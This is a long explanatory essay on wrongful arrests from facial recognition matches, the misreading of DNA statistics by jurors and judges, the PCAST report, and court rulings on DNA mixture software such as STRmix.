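If Parks had accepted a plea deal, he would probably have served his sentence without anyone re-examining the search. Dewayne Jackson accepted one, and the swapped DNA samples in his case were discovered only because his cousin was later convicted. Parks could not have hoped for similar luck, although testing the fingerprints and DNA from the scene might have helped him.

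A defendant may also never learn that police used facial recognition. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how this can happen. A face search leads police to a man, and they then find his car, some property or a confession. The file that reaches the defence presents this later evidence and omits the search. If a witness has picked him from a lineup, the warrant application can state only that a witness identified him. His lawyer will then probably question the witness's memory and eyesight without asking how his photo got into the lineup. In *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to hand over information about a face search, but the defence in that case already knew about the search.

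The known cases probably overrepresent people with unusually good alibis. Lipps and Kimberlee Williams were in other states, and Dillon was at the other end of Florida. If the software had returned a woman who lived a mile from one of the Maryland banks and had spent the afternoon home alone, she might have looked just as much like the thief and been unable to prove where she was. Any wrongly convicted people would probably include people like her, and their cases would be much less likely to make the news.

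Many of the crimes are also thefts and frauds with fairly short sentences, while organisations that investigate claims of innocence have limited resources and tend to focus on people serving decades. Even when a mistake is corrected, the evidence of it may disappear. Payne reports that a judge ordered the record of Nick's case expunged. This was fair to him, though she found that a police report that should have been removed still existed. Expungement also makes such cases harder to count.

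At least one conviction remains in dispute. In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man and photographed him with a phone. An analyst's face search led to Willie Lynch, who argued that he was not the seller. The officers identified him at trial, a jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to eight years. He never saw the photos of the other people the search returned. A Florida appeal court upheld the conviction in 2018 because he could not show that any of them looked like the seller. Lynch may well be guilty, so his case should not be counted as a proven error. But without the photos, he couldn't show whether the search had returned a more likely suspect.

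### Is the software or the detective to blame?

Police and the companies that supply them generally answer that facial recognition only provides leads, and that these arrests happened because officers ignored the rules. *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* reports a general view among supporters that the technology produces leads quickly and helps solve cases that might otherwise go unsolved. New York's police department said that in 2019 it handled 9,850 search requests and found 2,510 possible matches, some of them in murder and rape cases. Before it arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, the department also said that it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a match.

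One department produced thousands of leads in a year, while fewer than 20 wrongful arrests are publicly known for the whole country over more than six years. The ACLU's list therefore doesn't show that most searches end with an innocent person in jail. As with DNA, though, we can't calculate an error rate from the known cases, and a "possible match" may also have been wrong without leading to an arrest.

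Andrew Conlyn's case shows a good use of the technology. In 2017 he survived a car crash in Fort Myers, Florida, that killed his friend. Prosecutors believed he had been driving and charged him with vehicular homicide. Conlyn said he had been the passenger and a stranger had pulled him out of the wreck. A police body camera had filmed the stranger, but nobody had recorded his name. Years later Conlyn's lawyers got access to Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos collected from the internet, and it found the man within seconds. He confirmed Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

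The search worked as a lead should. Conlyn's lawyers did not need to rely on the software being right, because the man it found could tell them whether he had been at the crash and what he had seen. If it had found a lookalike, they would have wasted a phone call. When police use a search to find a suspect, a lookalike may well deny the crime, but a guilty man would too, so the denial doesn't show whether the match is correct.

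The police are right that the failures were human. In all five cases, an officer could have discovered the mistake with fairly ordinary detective work. Detroit's police chief at the time, James White, likewise blamed Woodruff's arrest on poor investigation rather than the software. But without the search, no detective in Fargo would have had reason to consider a grandmother in Tennessee. The software supplied an innocent person who looked like the culprit, and the officers then saw a match, as earlier experiments would lead one to expect. Warning officers that results are only leads doesn't do much to prevent this. St. Louis had such a warning when police arrested Gatlin, and so, according to Osorio's complaint, did the police in Florence, Kentucky.

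### Requiring other evidence before an arrest

Osorio's suit produced one of the clearest judicial statements so far on arrests based on AI matches. Police arrested him on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

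Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, which would give an officer qualified immunity from damages. Meredith rejected that defence at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This matters for cases like Kimberlee Williams's, in which the ACLU accuses police of concealing the facial recognition search from the court. A judge who reads that police have "identified" a suspect has no reason to ask which photos were searched or whether the match could be a lookalike.

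The ruling is an early one, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow a federal trial judge in Kentucky, and the rule he stated doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. Courts have long treated an eyewitness identification as a good reason to arrest someone, so a detective could try to satisfy the rule by showing the software's top candidate to a witness.

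In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's suit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules for its police. Officers can no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. They also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting him in a lineup because of a facial recognition search. Yu and Wessler write that Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law, so it also binds police departments that have not been sued. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police use of the technology.

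Other states' rules vary. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) distinguishes laws that deal with probable cause from those that limit searches to serious or violent crimes. A law of the second kind would have prevented the face search in the Woodbridge snack theft only if it didn't count the thief's escape as a serious crime. It would not have helped Gatlin, because the attack on the guard was plainly serious. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a search does not by itself establish probable cause. Another, from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, calls for departments to keep records of searches in line with the rules on evidence that could help the defence.

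Omitting a facial recognition search from a warrant application can also damage a prosecution, even when nobody has shown that the match was wrong. In a Cleveland murder case, police thought a man filmed in a convenience store resembled the shooter in build, hair, clothing and walk. A Clearview search gave his name as Tolbert, and police obtained a warrant to search his home. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* describes how a judge threw out what they found, ruling that the match did not amount to probable cause. Prosecutors appealed. The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, supported the ruling, arguing that the detective had deliberately or recklessly made false statements in the warrant application.

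The Detroit settlement also requires the department to review its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. If it finds an arrest made without independent evidence, it must tell the county prosecutor. The review applies whether or not the person had an alibi, hired a good lawyer or pleaded guilty.

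## How do jurors weigh technical evidence they cannot check?

In most of the known facial recognition cases, prosecutors dropped the charges before trial. But juries convicted Timothy Durham, Josiah Sutton and Farah Jama after hearing evidence of false DNA matches. The jurors could not rerun the tests, so they had to rely on an expert's explanation and, often, on a statistic that is easy to misread.

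Researchers have studied how people weigh such evidence by giving invented or adapted cases to students, online volunteers and people summoned for jury duty. People often give a match too little weight rather than simply believing whatever the laboratory reports. They are more likely to give it too much weight when a coincidental match is extremely improbable but a laboratory mistake is not, as is usual with modern DNA evidence.

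### The prosecutor's fallacy

In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which nobody corrected a statistical mistake at trial. In 1994 someone raped a nine-year-old girl in a trailer park in Nevada. Renee Romero, a DNA analyst, testified that semen from the girl's underwear matched Troy Brown, who lived in the park, and that the random match probability was one in three million.

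The prosecutor then asked how likely it was that the DNA was Brown's. Romero agreed that the answer was one minus one in three million, or 99.999967%. She also agreed that there was only a 0.000033% chance that it was not his. When the judge asked whether the percentage was "the same math just expressed differently", she said yes. In closing, the prosecutor told the jurors they could be "99.999967 percent sure", and they convicted Brown.

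The chance that an unrelated person picked at random would match was one in three million. Romero presented this as the chance that the DNA came from someone other than Brown, which is a different quantity. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, after hearing an experienced prosecutor insist on the same reasoning. In their counterexample, a man owns a briefcase, as does every lawyer but only one person in ten in the general population. That doesn't make him 90% likely to be a lawyer, because most briefcase owners do something else.

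The correct answer depends on how many other people could have left the DNA. Suppose that it came from either Brown or one of 1,000 unrelated men, all equally likely before the test. By the odds formula, the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 times a likelihood ratio of three million give 3,000 to 1, or about 99.97%. Kaye (2009), in *False, But Highly Persuasive*, works through the same odds in a commentary on the case. Larger pools give very different results:

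| Other men who could have left the DNA | Odds that it is Brown's | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million to 1 | 99.99997% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 to 1 | 99.97% |
| 3 million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 30 million | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The prosecutor's figure was therefore right only if there was one other suspect, exactly as likely as Brown to be guilty. But the correct figure is hardly lower with 1,000 other suspects, so the fallacy probably made little difference in this case if they were men unrelated to Brown. It matters much more when there are a huge number of possible suspects or the matching trait is common. In an example from Thompson and Schumann, a suspect is 20% likely to be guilty based on other evidence, and he then matches a blood type that 10% of people have. The match raises the probability of guilt to 71%, while the prosecutor's reasoning would give 90%.

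The more serious problem at Brown's trial was that he had four brothers, two of whom lived nearby. Romero put the chance that a brother would match at one in 6,500 and said it would not change with two brothers. Laurence Mueller, a biologist whom the defence consulted years later, calculated one in 263 for a single brother and one in 132 for at least one of two. If each of the two nearby brothers had been as likely as Brown to be the source before the DNA test, the chance that the semen came from one of them would have been about 0.8%, more than 20,000 times the chance the jury heard.

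This calculation is probably too favourable to Brown, because there was evidence that both brothers were sober and had gone to bed early. Romero had also tested other genetic locations that the prosecution did not emphasise. With all of them included, Kaye puts the chance of a match with any one brother at about one in 4,500. Testing the brothers' DNA would have been more useful than any of these estimates.

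Two lower federal courts set the conviction aside, but the US Supreme Court reversed them. The state conceded that Romero had committed the prosecutor's fallacy. But the justices had to decide whether a rational jury could have convicted Brown on all the evidence, and they thought the DNA match remained powerful even with Mueller's figures. Brown also argued that the misleading testimony had made his trial unfair, but he raised this argument too late. The decision did not approve the testimony or show that Brown was innocent. According to a teaching case from the National Academies, this is the only time the Supreme Court has examined the substance of DNA testimony.

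### Dismissing a match because others would match too

Thompson and Schumann heard the opposite mistake from a defence lawyer and named it the defense attorney's fallacy. The fallacy is to treat a match as irrelevant because many other people share the trait. If one person in 100 has the attacker's blood type, a city of a million contains about 10,000 people with it, so the suspect is supposedly just one of 10,000. But hardly any of the others are suspects for any other reason.

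In *Statistics in the Jury Box*, Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007) tested this argument with one of the most realistic experiments on the subject. They showed a 70-minute filmed trial to 480 people who had answered a jury summons in Delaware, and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. The case, adapted from a real one, involved a masked bank robber who had thrown away a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood. The mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and it distinguishes them less well than ordinary DNA.

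An FBI analyst testified that the test would exclude 99.98% of white men, which left about six in the area who could have been the source. A defence expert objected that the FBI had not counted near matches, even though its own rules would not exclude them. She calculated that 57 men could have been the source. Defence counsel then argued that the match was worthless.

Her correction was reasonable, but even by her figure, only about one man in 500 would match. If the other evidence gave a 10% chance that the hairs were the defendant's, the match would raise it to about 98%. If there were no other evidence, he would be one of 57 men who match, and nobody should convict him. A match that other people share may therefore not be enough on its own, but it is still relevant.

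Many of the jurors were nevertheless inclined to accept the defence's argument, and fewer seemed to commit the prosecutor's fallacy. But the comparison was uneven, because the defence lawyer in the film argued for the defence's fallacy, while the researchers had the prosecutor avoid the prosecutor's fallacy.

In their second experiment, Thompson and Schumann gave 73 students both the prosecution's and the defence's arguments. In their invented murder case, a detective thinks a man with a bandaged wound is 10% likely to be the killer, then learns that the man shares the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. The correct updated figure is 92%, but the students' answers averaged 28%, and two-thirds of the students left the figure at 10% at least once. The defence's argument was called correct by 69% of students and the prosecution's by 29%, while only 22% recognised that both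 were wrong.

### Why one in a billion can mean one in a thousand

As in the earlier burglary example, a laboratory that reports one false match in every thousand comparisons between different people limits the likelihood ratio to about 1,000. The table adds the chance of a laboratory error to the chance of a coincidence and divides 1 by the total. Beyond a certain point a rarer profile barely helps, but a more careful laboratory does:

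| Random match probability | Likelihood ratio with no laboratory errors | With one false match in 1,000 | With one false match in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 990 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 999 | 91,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The same ceiling applies to any other way an innocent person could match. Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, gives an example from the O.J. Simpson trial, where the defence alleged that police had planted blood. If a juror thought there was a 20% chance of this, the blood's likelihood ratio for Simpson's presence at the scene could not exceed 5, however rare the profile was.

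Koehler and two colleagues estimated the false match rate from tests between 1988 and 1994 in which dozens of laboratories compared samples of known origin. Their estimates ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand. Modern laboratories may do much better. In 1996, a National Research Council committee argued that experts should not combine an average error rate with the match probability, because the average does not give the chance of error in a particular case.

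Koehler replied that every laboratory can find reasons to think itself better than average, and they can't all be right. A laboratory's own record would be better evidence, but few had taken enough tests. Ten tests without a mistake are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and even 100 are compatible with 3%. The committee was right that circumstances matter, since a successful retest with new samples would make a mix-up much less likely. But leaving error out of the calculation assumes a rate of zero, which the test results had ruled out.

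### How wording changes the verdict

Thompson and Schumann's first experiment presented the same statistic in two ways. It gave 144 students a case in which a masked man robbed a liquor shop and police found a hair in his mask that was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Some students read that there was only a 2% chance the suspect's hair would match if he was innocent. Others read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

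| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered 98%, as in the prosecutor's fallacy | 22% | 4% |
| Gave the match no weight | 8% | 17% |
| Average estimate that he was guilty | 72% | 53% |

A student who began at 50% would reach 98% by the correct calculation, so that answer alone does not prove faulty reasoning. But students commonly used the fallacy when the researchers asked them to explain this answer.

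Likelihood ratios, which DNA mixture software reports, are also easy to misread. In 1996 Koehler gave 256 people eligible for jury service a rape case with a DNA match and varied only the statistic. One group read that about one person in 100 would share the profile. Another read the corresponding likelihood ratio, which was that the match was about 100 times more likely if the defendant was the source than if he was not. A third read that, given the match, he was about 100 times more likely to be the source than not, which a DNA test alone cannot establish. Some people in each group saw 1,000 instead of 100.

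Of those given the frequency, 21% voted guilty, compared with 35% of those given the likelihood ratio and 41% of those given the overstated version. The difference between the last two could have been chance, so people seem to have read the correct likelihood ratio much like the overstatement. Changing 100 to 1,000 had no detectable effect, although it makes the evidence ten times stronger. Experts also confuse the two statements. In a Texas case that year, the director of a DNA laboratory calculated a likelihood ratio of 14,961 and testified that the defendant was that many times more likely than a random man to be the father.

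### Too little weight or too much?

To judge whether people give a match the right weight, researchers usually ask how likely guilt is before and after the DNA evidence, then compare the change with the odds formula. The main experiments disagree:

| Experiment | Chance of coincidence | Chance of laboratory error | Weight people gave the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Schumann | 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 | not given | too little |
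| Schklar and Diamond | 1 in 50 or 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion or 1 in 50 | too little |
| Nance and Morris | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000, for some groups | too little |
| Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson | 1 in a trillion (jury pool) | varied | about right, but too much if error was fairly likely |

In *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, Schklar and Diamond (1999) presented a DNA match with two risks of being false, one of 1 in 50 and the other tiny. The larger risk was coincidence in one version and laboratory error in another. The total chance of a false match was about 2% in both, so the match deserved the same weight. Kaye and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that people undervalued the match. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris (2005) also found that people undervalued DNA evidence, but did so less when the statistic was better explained.

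Some of this apparent undervaluing may have been reasonable. In the earliest studies, researchers did not mention laboratory mistakes to participants and calculated the correct answer as if none could occur. Suppose a student in the liquor shop experiment began at 25% and assumed that the laboratory would wrongly report a match one time in ten. The hair should then have raised the student's estimate to about 74%, which is close to the 72% that one of the groups gave and well below the 93% that the researchers calculated for the students overall.

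The answer scale was another problem. Someone who already thinks a defendant is 90% likely to be guilty has little room to move on a scale that ends at 100%, even if the evidence becomes a thousand times stronger. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, point out that such designs made it hard to detect people giving a match too much weight. They used a scale that runs up to odds such as 9,999,999 in 10 million, and tested students first and then members of a California county's jury pool.

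People's average estimates were generally in line with the formula. Their estimates and verdicts also moved in the right direction when the chance of a false report changed. But people gave the match too much weight when that chance was high compared with the random match probability. The chance was also comparatively high in Adam Scott's case, which involved a one-in-a-billion figure and a reused tray but never reached a jury.

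The type of evidence also affects how well people weigh it. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) gave 541 online participants either a DNA match or a shoe print match. They asked each person how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error and a frame-up were, then used the answers to calculate how much the match should have changed that person's estimate of guilt. Participants gave DNA about as much weight as their answers implied, but gave shoe prints too little. Both fallacies were common and were associated with people's verdicts, so individual jurors can make opposite mistakes even when their average judgment is reasonable.

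### Cross-examination, opposing experts and instructions

In cross-examination, a defence lawyer can restate a small percentage as the number of people who would match. The shop robbery experiment suggests that this helps jurors avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, since far fewer students committed it when they read about 20,000 matching people. But it can also encourage jurors to ignore a good match. The witness may also answer a reasonable question incorrectly. In Brown's trial, the incorrect figure of one in 6,500 came up after his own lawyer asked whether having brothers changed the statistics.

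An opposing expert probably helps jurors weigh technical evidence. In the filmed bank robbery trial, most jurors accepted the defence expert's criticism of the FBI's calculation. But every jury heard her, so the experiment cannot show how many verdicts she changed. At Brown's trial, the defence called no expert. Brown's lawyer had consulted one, who found no problem with the test procedures.

Experiments on telling jurors about laboratory error have had mixed results. A 1995 study by Koehler, Chia and Lindsey used a random match probability of one in a billion and a laboratory error rate of either one in 50 or one in 1,000. According to Kaye and colleagues, mock jurors who heard only the match probability convicted twice as often as those who also heard the error rate or received a single figure combining the two. Nance and Morris, however, found that disclosing an error rate of one in 1,000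 did not lower convictions, although it should have cut the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to just under 1,000. Jurors may have thought the rate too small to matter, or may already have allowed for mistakes.

Judges' instructions haven't reliably solved the problem either. Schklar and Diamond explained to people how to combine the chance of coincidence with the chance of laboratory error, but they still undervalued the match. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered either a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison. Information about error rates led them to give less weight to the fingerprint comparison but not to the voice comparison, which they trusted less to begin with.

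Giving jurors the numbers as counts of people seems more promising. Kaye and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Samuel Lindsey and others in which participants gave more correct answers after seeing how many true and false matches to expect. If a laboratory falsely reports a match for one in 1,000 innocent people, an expert could tell jurors to expect about ten false matches among 10,000 innocent people, a figure they can use without multiplying any odds.

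### Are judges better at this?

There is less evidence on judges, and much of it is individual examples. In a trial without a jury, like Nick Hillary's in New York, a judge who excludes a result still knows what it was and must try to ignore it. Judges may also have to weigh technical evidence themselves, and legal training does not necessarily prepare them for the statistics. In the earlier experiments reviewed by Kaye and colleagues, jurists tended to misjudge DNA statistics, as did the students and mock jurors.

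The judge at Brown's trial did not notice the prosecutor's fallacy. The appeal judges did, but Kaye shows that they made mistakes of their own. They said that the true chance of a matching brother was almost 100 times the figure Romero had given, but they were comparing her figure for one brother with Mueller's figure for any of four. Mueller's four included two brothers who lived with their parents in Utah, more than 440 miles away by road, one of them aged 13.

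Koehler encountered a different misunderstanding when he appeared as an expert in Virginia in 1995. The judge would not let him discuss errors in other laboratories' tests because there was no evidence that the Virginia laboratory had made any. But a laboratory with no known errors may have taken too few tests to reveal its error rate.

In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), public defenders recalled that some judges had admitted probabilistic genotyping results because they assumed the software was as reliable as traditional DNA testing. These recollections come from one side and can't show how often this happens. But the assumption would be a bad one for a complex mixture, where the result can depend on how many people the analyst assumes contributed DNA.

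### AI output and human experts

In *AI evidence in jury trials*, a Thomson Reuters article, Runyon (2025) warns that jurors are prone to treat AI outputs as factual. A good test would give some mock jurors a conclusion from an AI system and others the same conclusion from a human expert, but such experiments are still scarce.

*Hypothetical Courtroom* comes fairly close to testing how jurors weigh AI outputs. Participants read one of four versions of a trial with a psychopathic defendant. The researchers looked at the effects of brain images, the expert's gender and the expert's use of AI, and found a significant drop in confidence in the expert. Four versions can't cover all eight combinations of these features, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate. The study also concerned an expert who used AI, not a machine's conclusion presented by itself.

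Another study, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), tested whether people can spot fake photographic evidence. The 136 adult participants, who had no specialist training, each judged 20 evidence photographs after a warning that some might be AI-generated. The study did not measure how much people would trust a face match or risk score that software actually produced.

Older experiments give some reason to doubt that technology alone impresses jurors. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) reports an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation on forensic evidence. The technology's sophistication did not affect how strong people thought the evidence was, but the examiner's background and experience had a strong effect. Scientific testing of the method had an inconsistent effect online and none in the jury simulation. CSAFE likewise reports that jurors trust new techniques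 less, even when they are more reliable. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, labels from a computer swayed volunteers no more than labels from a human.

The public defenders interviewed in 2024, by contrast, felt that jurors and judges accepted forensic software too readily, partly because they trusted both the technology and the police and scientists who used it. Both accounts could be right if jurors regard an AI result as the work of the person presenting it. An analyst with 20 years' experience could then make a program persuasive even if nobody had validated it for the kind of evidence in the case.

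## Why did judges and defence lawyers not catch the errors?

Jurors hear only the technical evidence that a judge admits, and they usually learn about its weaknesses only if a defence lawyer has found them. Both safeguards work only if someone examines how the laboratory or software reached its result in that case. Judges have often relied on earlier rulings instead, and defence lawyers often couldn't pay for an expert or get the records an expert would need.

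### A bloodstain on a watch

In the late 1980s defence lawyers rarely challenged DNA evidence. It was new and impressive, and a challenge could cost more than they or their clients could afford, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2017). Some judges also believed that any error in the test would be noticed. In *People v. Wesley* (1988), a New York judge accepted that if a laboratory performed any step badly, "no result at all would be registered". If that were true, any result would prove that the laboratory had done the test properly.

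*People v. Castro* showed that it was not true. In February 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police found blood on the watch of a suspect, Joseph Castro, who said the blood was his own. A private laboratory, Lifecodes, reported that it matched Ponce's. Its scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one, according to King's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

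In 1989, Judge Gerald Sheindlin of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, held a 12-week pretrial hearing on the test. The transcript was about 5,000 pages long. The defence called five scientists, including Eric Lander, who later served on PCAST, the White House science council.

They found several serious problems. At one genetic location, Lifecodes' film showed two unexplained bands, which might have come from contamination. The laboratory could have repeated the step or checked for bacterial DNA, but it did neither, and by the time of the hearing it was too late. It had also tested whether the blood was a man's or a woman's without the necessary controls. It had used one rule to decide whether two bands matched and a different one to estimate how many people would match. Accepting matches within a wide margin but counting only people within a narrow one makes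 a match look rarer than it is. The defence recalled two of the prosecution's scientists, who agreed that the result with the unexplained bands was inconclusive.

Sheindlin barred the evidence that the blood was Ponce's but allowed the evidence that it was not Castro's, which none of the experts disputed. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, so the ruling did not save an innocent man. Lifecodes had reached the correct conclusion, but it had not done the work needed to establish it.

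PCAST later credited the ruling with bringing scientists together to develop the reliable laboratory methods that made analysis of DNA from a single person the "gold standard" of forensic science.

Sheindlin asked whether scientists accepted the theory of DNA identification, whether they accepted the techniques, and whether the laboratory had carried them out properly. The Frye test, which New York used, clearly covered the first two questions. Some judges left the third to the jury, but Sheindlin thought a judge should first examine evidence this complicated and persuasive. He also proposed that whoever offers DNA evidence should have to give the other side the records behind it.

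### Relying on earlier rulings

When Sheindlin ruled, he could find no earlier decision rejecting DNA evidence under Frye. Rulings on DNA mixture software later became almost as one-sided. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, cited nine earlier decisions to support its view that scientists generally accept STRmix. In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit, also a federal appeal court, cited testimony that courts had admitted TrueAllele in 37 American cases. The Federal Judicial Center notes that most hearings on such software had raised no concerns about it.

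Some reliance on precedent is sensible, since no court can spend 12 weeks on every stain. But nine rulings shouldn't be counted as nine separate tests of the software, because the judges may have heard from the same developer or cited one another. A ruling about a mixture with plenty of DNA is also little guide to a mixture with a few cells from the suspect. Earlier decisions can help show that scientists accept a technique, but not that a laboratory used it properly on a sample those judges never considered.

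Sometimes a judge skips the hearing. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, found that a trial judge had been wrong to admit a STRmix result without one, and that the error was not harmless. The Third Circuit, which was not bound by that decision, declined to follow it in Anderson's case, where the trial judge had held a two-day hearing.

### What PCAST asked of a forensic method

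In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), PCAST tried to give judges a better basis for their decisions than precedent. It distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and have measured its accuracy under conditions suited to its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case. PCAST linked these to Rule 702's separate requirements of a reliable method and a reliable application.

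A method has foundational validity only if more than one research group has tested it and estimated how often it gives the wrong answer. If the method depends on human judgement, researchers must give many examiners samples of known origin and count their mistakes. PCAST insisted that experience, certification and agreement among practitioners cannot replace these tests. It wrote that an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless" without an estimate of accuracy.

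Analysis of DNA from one person and of simple two-person mixtures passed PCAST's review, though PCAST warned that human error is much more likely than a coincidental match. Relying on an analyst's judgement to interpret complex mixtures failed. Software for interpreting mixtures passed only for samples from three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Its results outside that range might still be right, but too few studies had tested it there.

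The Justice Department objected on the day the report came out, saying that PCAST had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. PCAST (2017) reports that the council asked for these studies and received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

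The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) reports that Loretta Lynch, then attorney general, had already refused to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors* announced a longer rebuttal in January 2021, after several courts had cited PCAST in limiting what firearms examiners could tell juries. The department disputed PCAST's claims that comparing features such as marks on bullets is a kind of measurement science and that only studies of PCAST's preferred design could validate it.

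Innocence Project's *January 13, 2021 DOJ Statement on PCAST report* (2021), a letter to the acting attorney general, accused the Justice Department of rejecting scientific principles. In June, Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), made on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract its January statement.

The department reasonably argued that scientists can learn about a method in more than one way, but its objection has less force for DNA software, because testers can easily prepare mixtures from known people. John Buckleton, the STRmix developer, agreed with PCAST that such testing was necessary. Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele, told PCAST the testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his approach to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. Even if the mathematics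 is sound, the program relies on assumptions about how DNA behaves in a test, and wrong assumptions can produce a wrong answer.

PCAST advised judges to compare the case sample with the samples in the published studies, looking at the amount and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the suspect's share. A Michigan case then in progress tested that advice.

### Eight or nine cells on a gun

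In September 2015 Daniel Gissantaner argued with his neighbours over parking in a shared driveway. One of them called the police and said that Gissantaner, whose earlier felony conviction barred him from having a gun, was armed. Police found a pistol in a locked chest in his house. *United States v. Gissantaner* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2019) explains why the case depended almost entirely on DNA. The chest belonged to Cory Patton, the boyfriend of Gissantaner's stepdaughter. Patton lived in the house, had the only key and was also a convicted felon. He told police that he had taken the gun from Gissantaner, but also that he had found it on the kitchen counter. Gissantaner faced at least 15 years in prison.

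The state police laboratory found DNA from three people on the gun, most of it female. STRmix attributed 68% of the DNA to one person, 25% to another and 7% to a third. The 7% was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or the DNA from eight or nine cells. STRmix calculated that the DNA profile was at least 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner and two unknown people had contributed than if three unknown people had.

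Judge Janet Neff appointed two experts of her own. Michael Coble, a MIX13 researcher, considered the result valid. Dan Krane, a biologist, pointed out that 7% was far below PCAST's limit and that the laboratory did not appear to have validated STRmix for so little DNA. Neff excluded the result in October 2019. The prosecution appealed before trial, and the Sixth Circuit reversed her decision in March 2021.

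| | Trial judge | Appeal court |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Too little evidence of testing on samples like this one | The software can be tested, and scientists had tested it many times |
| Peer review | Too few studies by people independent of the developers | Anonymous review by other scientists is enough |
| Errors and standards | No controlling standards, and a sample at the outer limits | A low rate of false inclusions, and guidelines that the laboratory followed |
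| General acceptance | Still controversial for small amounts of DNA in complex mixtures | More than 45 laboratories used it, including the FBI's |

The laboratory's original validation summary did not mention mixtures like the one on the gun. Prosecutors later produced data showing that the laboratory had tested some, including a prepared mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 3.2% of the DNA, or 32 picograms. But the data did not include the likelihood ratios or the rate of false matches. Krane wanted those figures because they would show when analysts should stop trusting the software.

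The appeal judges thought the defence could raise the missing figures in cross-examination. They added that Neff should have accepted the prosecution's offer of more data, and that Krane was not independent, because he was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert and had already worked on the case. Those criticisms are fair, but knowing that a laboratory has run the software on very small samples does not tell a court how often the software got them wrong. The prosecution had to establish reliability, yet the judges counted it against Gissantaner that he had offered no study showing that STRmix fails with small amounts of DNA.

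They also relied on a study of 300,000 people who had not contributed to the mixtures. STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low ratios. This is encouraging, but it can't directly confirm a ratio of 49 million. If that ratio is accurate, no more than one non-contributor in 49 million should score that high. Suppose the ratio was a hundred times too high, so that one in 490,000 did. If the study made one comparison per person, the expected number of such scores would be only about 0.6, and the chance of seeing none would be about 54%, so the study would probably miss even that large an error. The result also depends on how many of the mixtures were as difficult as the one on the gun.

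Even a correct ratio would not show that Gissantaner had held the gun. The appeal court suggested that Patton might have picked up Gissantaner's DNA by shaking hands with him or touching the same objects, then transferred it to the gun. The judges left that question to the jury.

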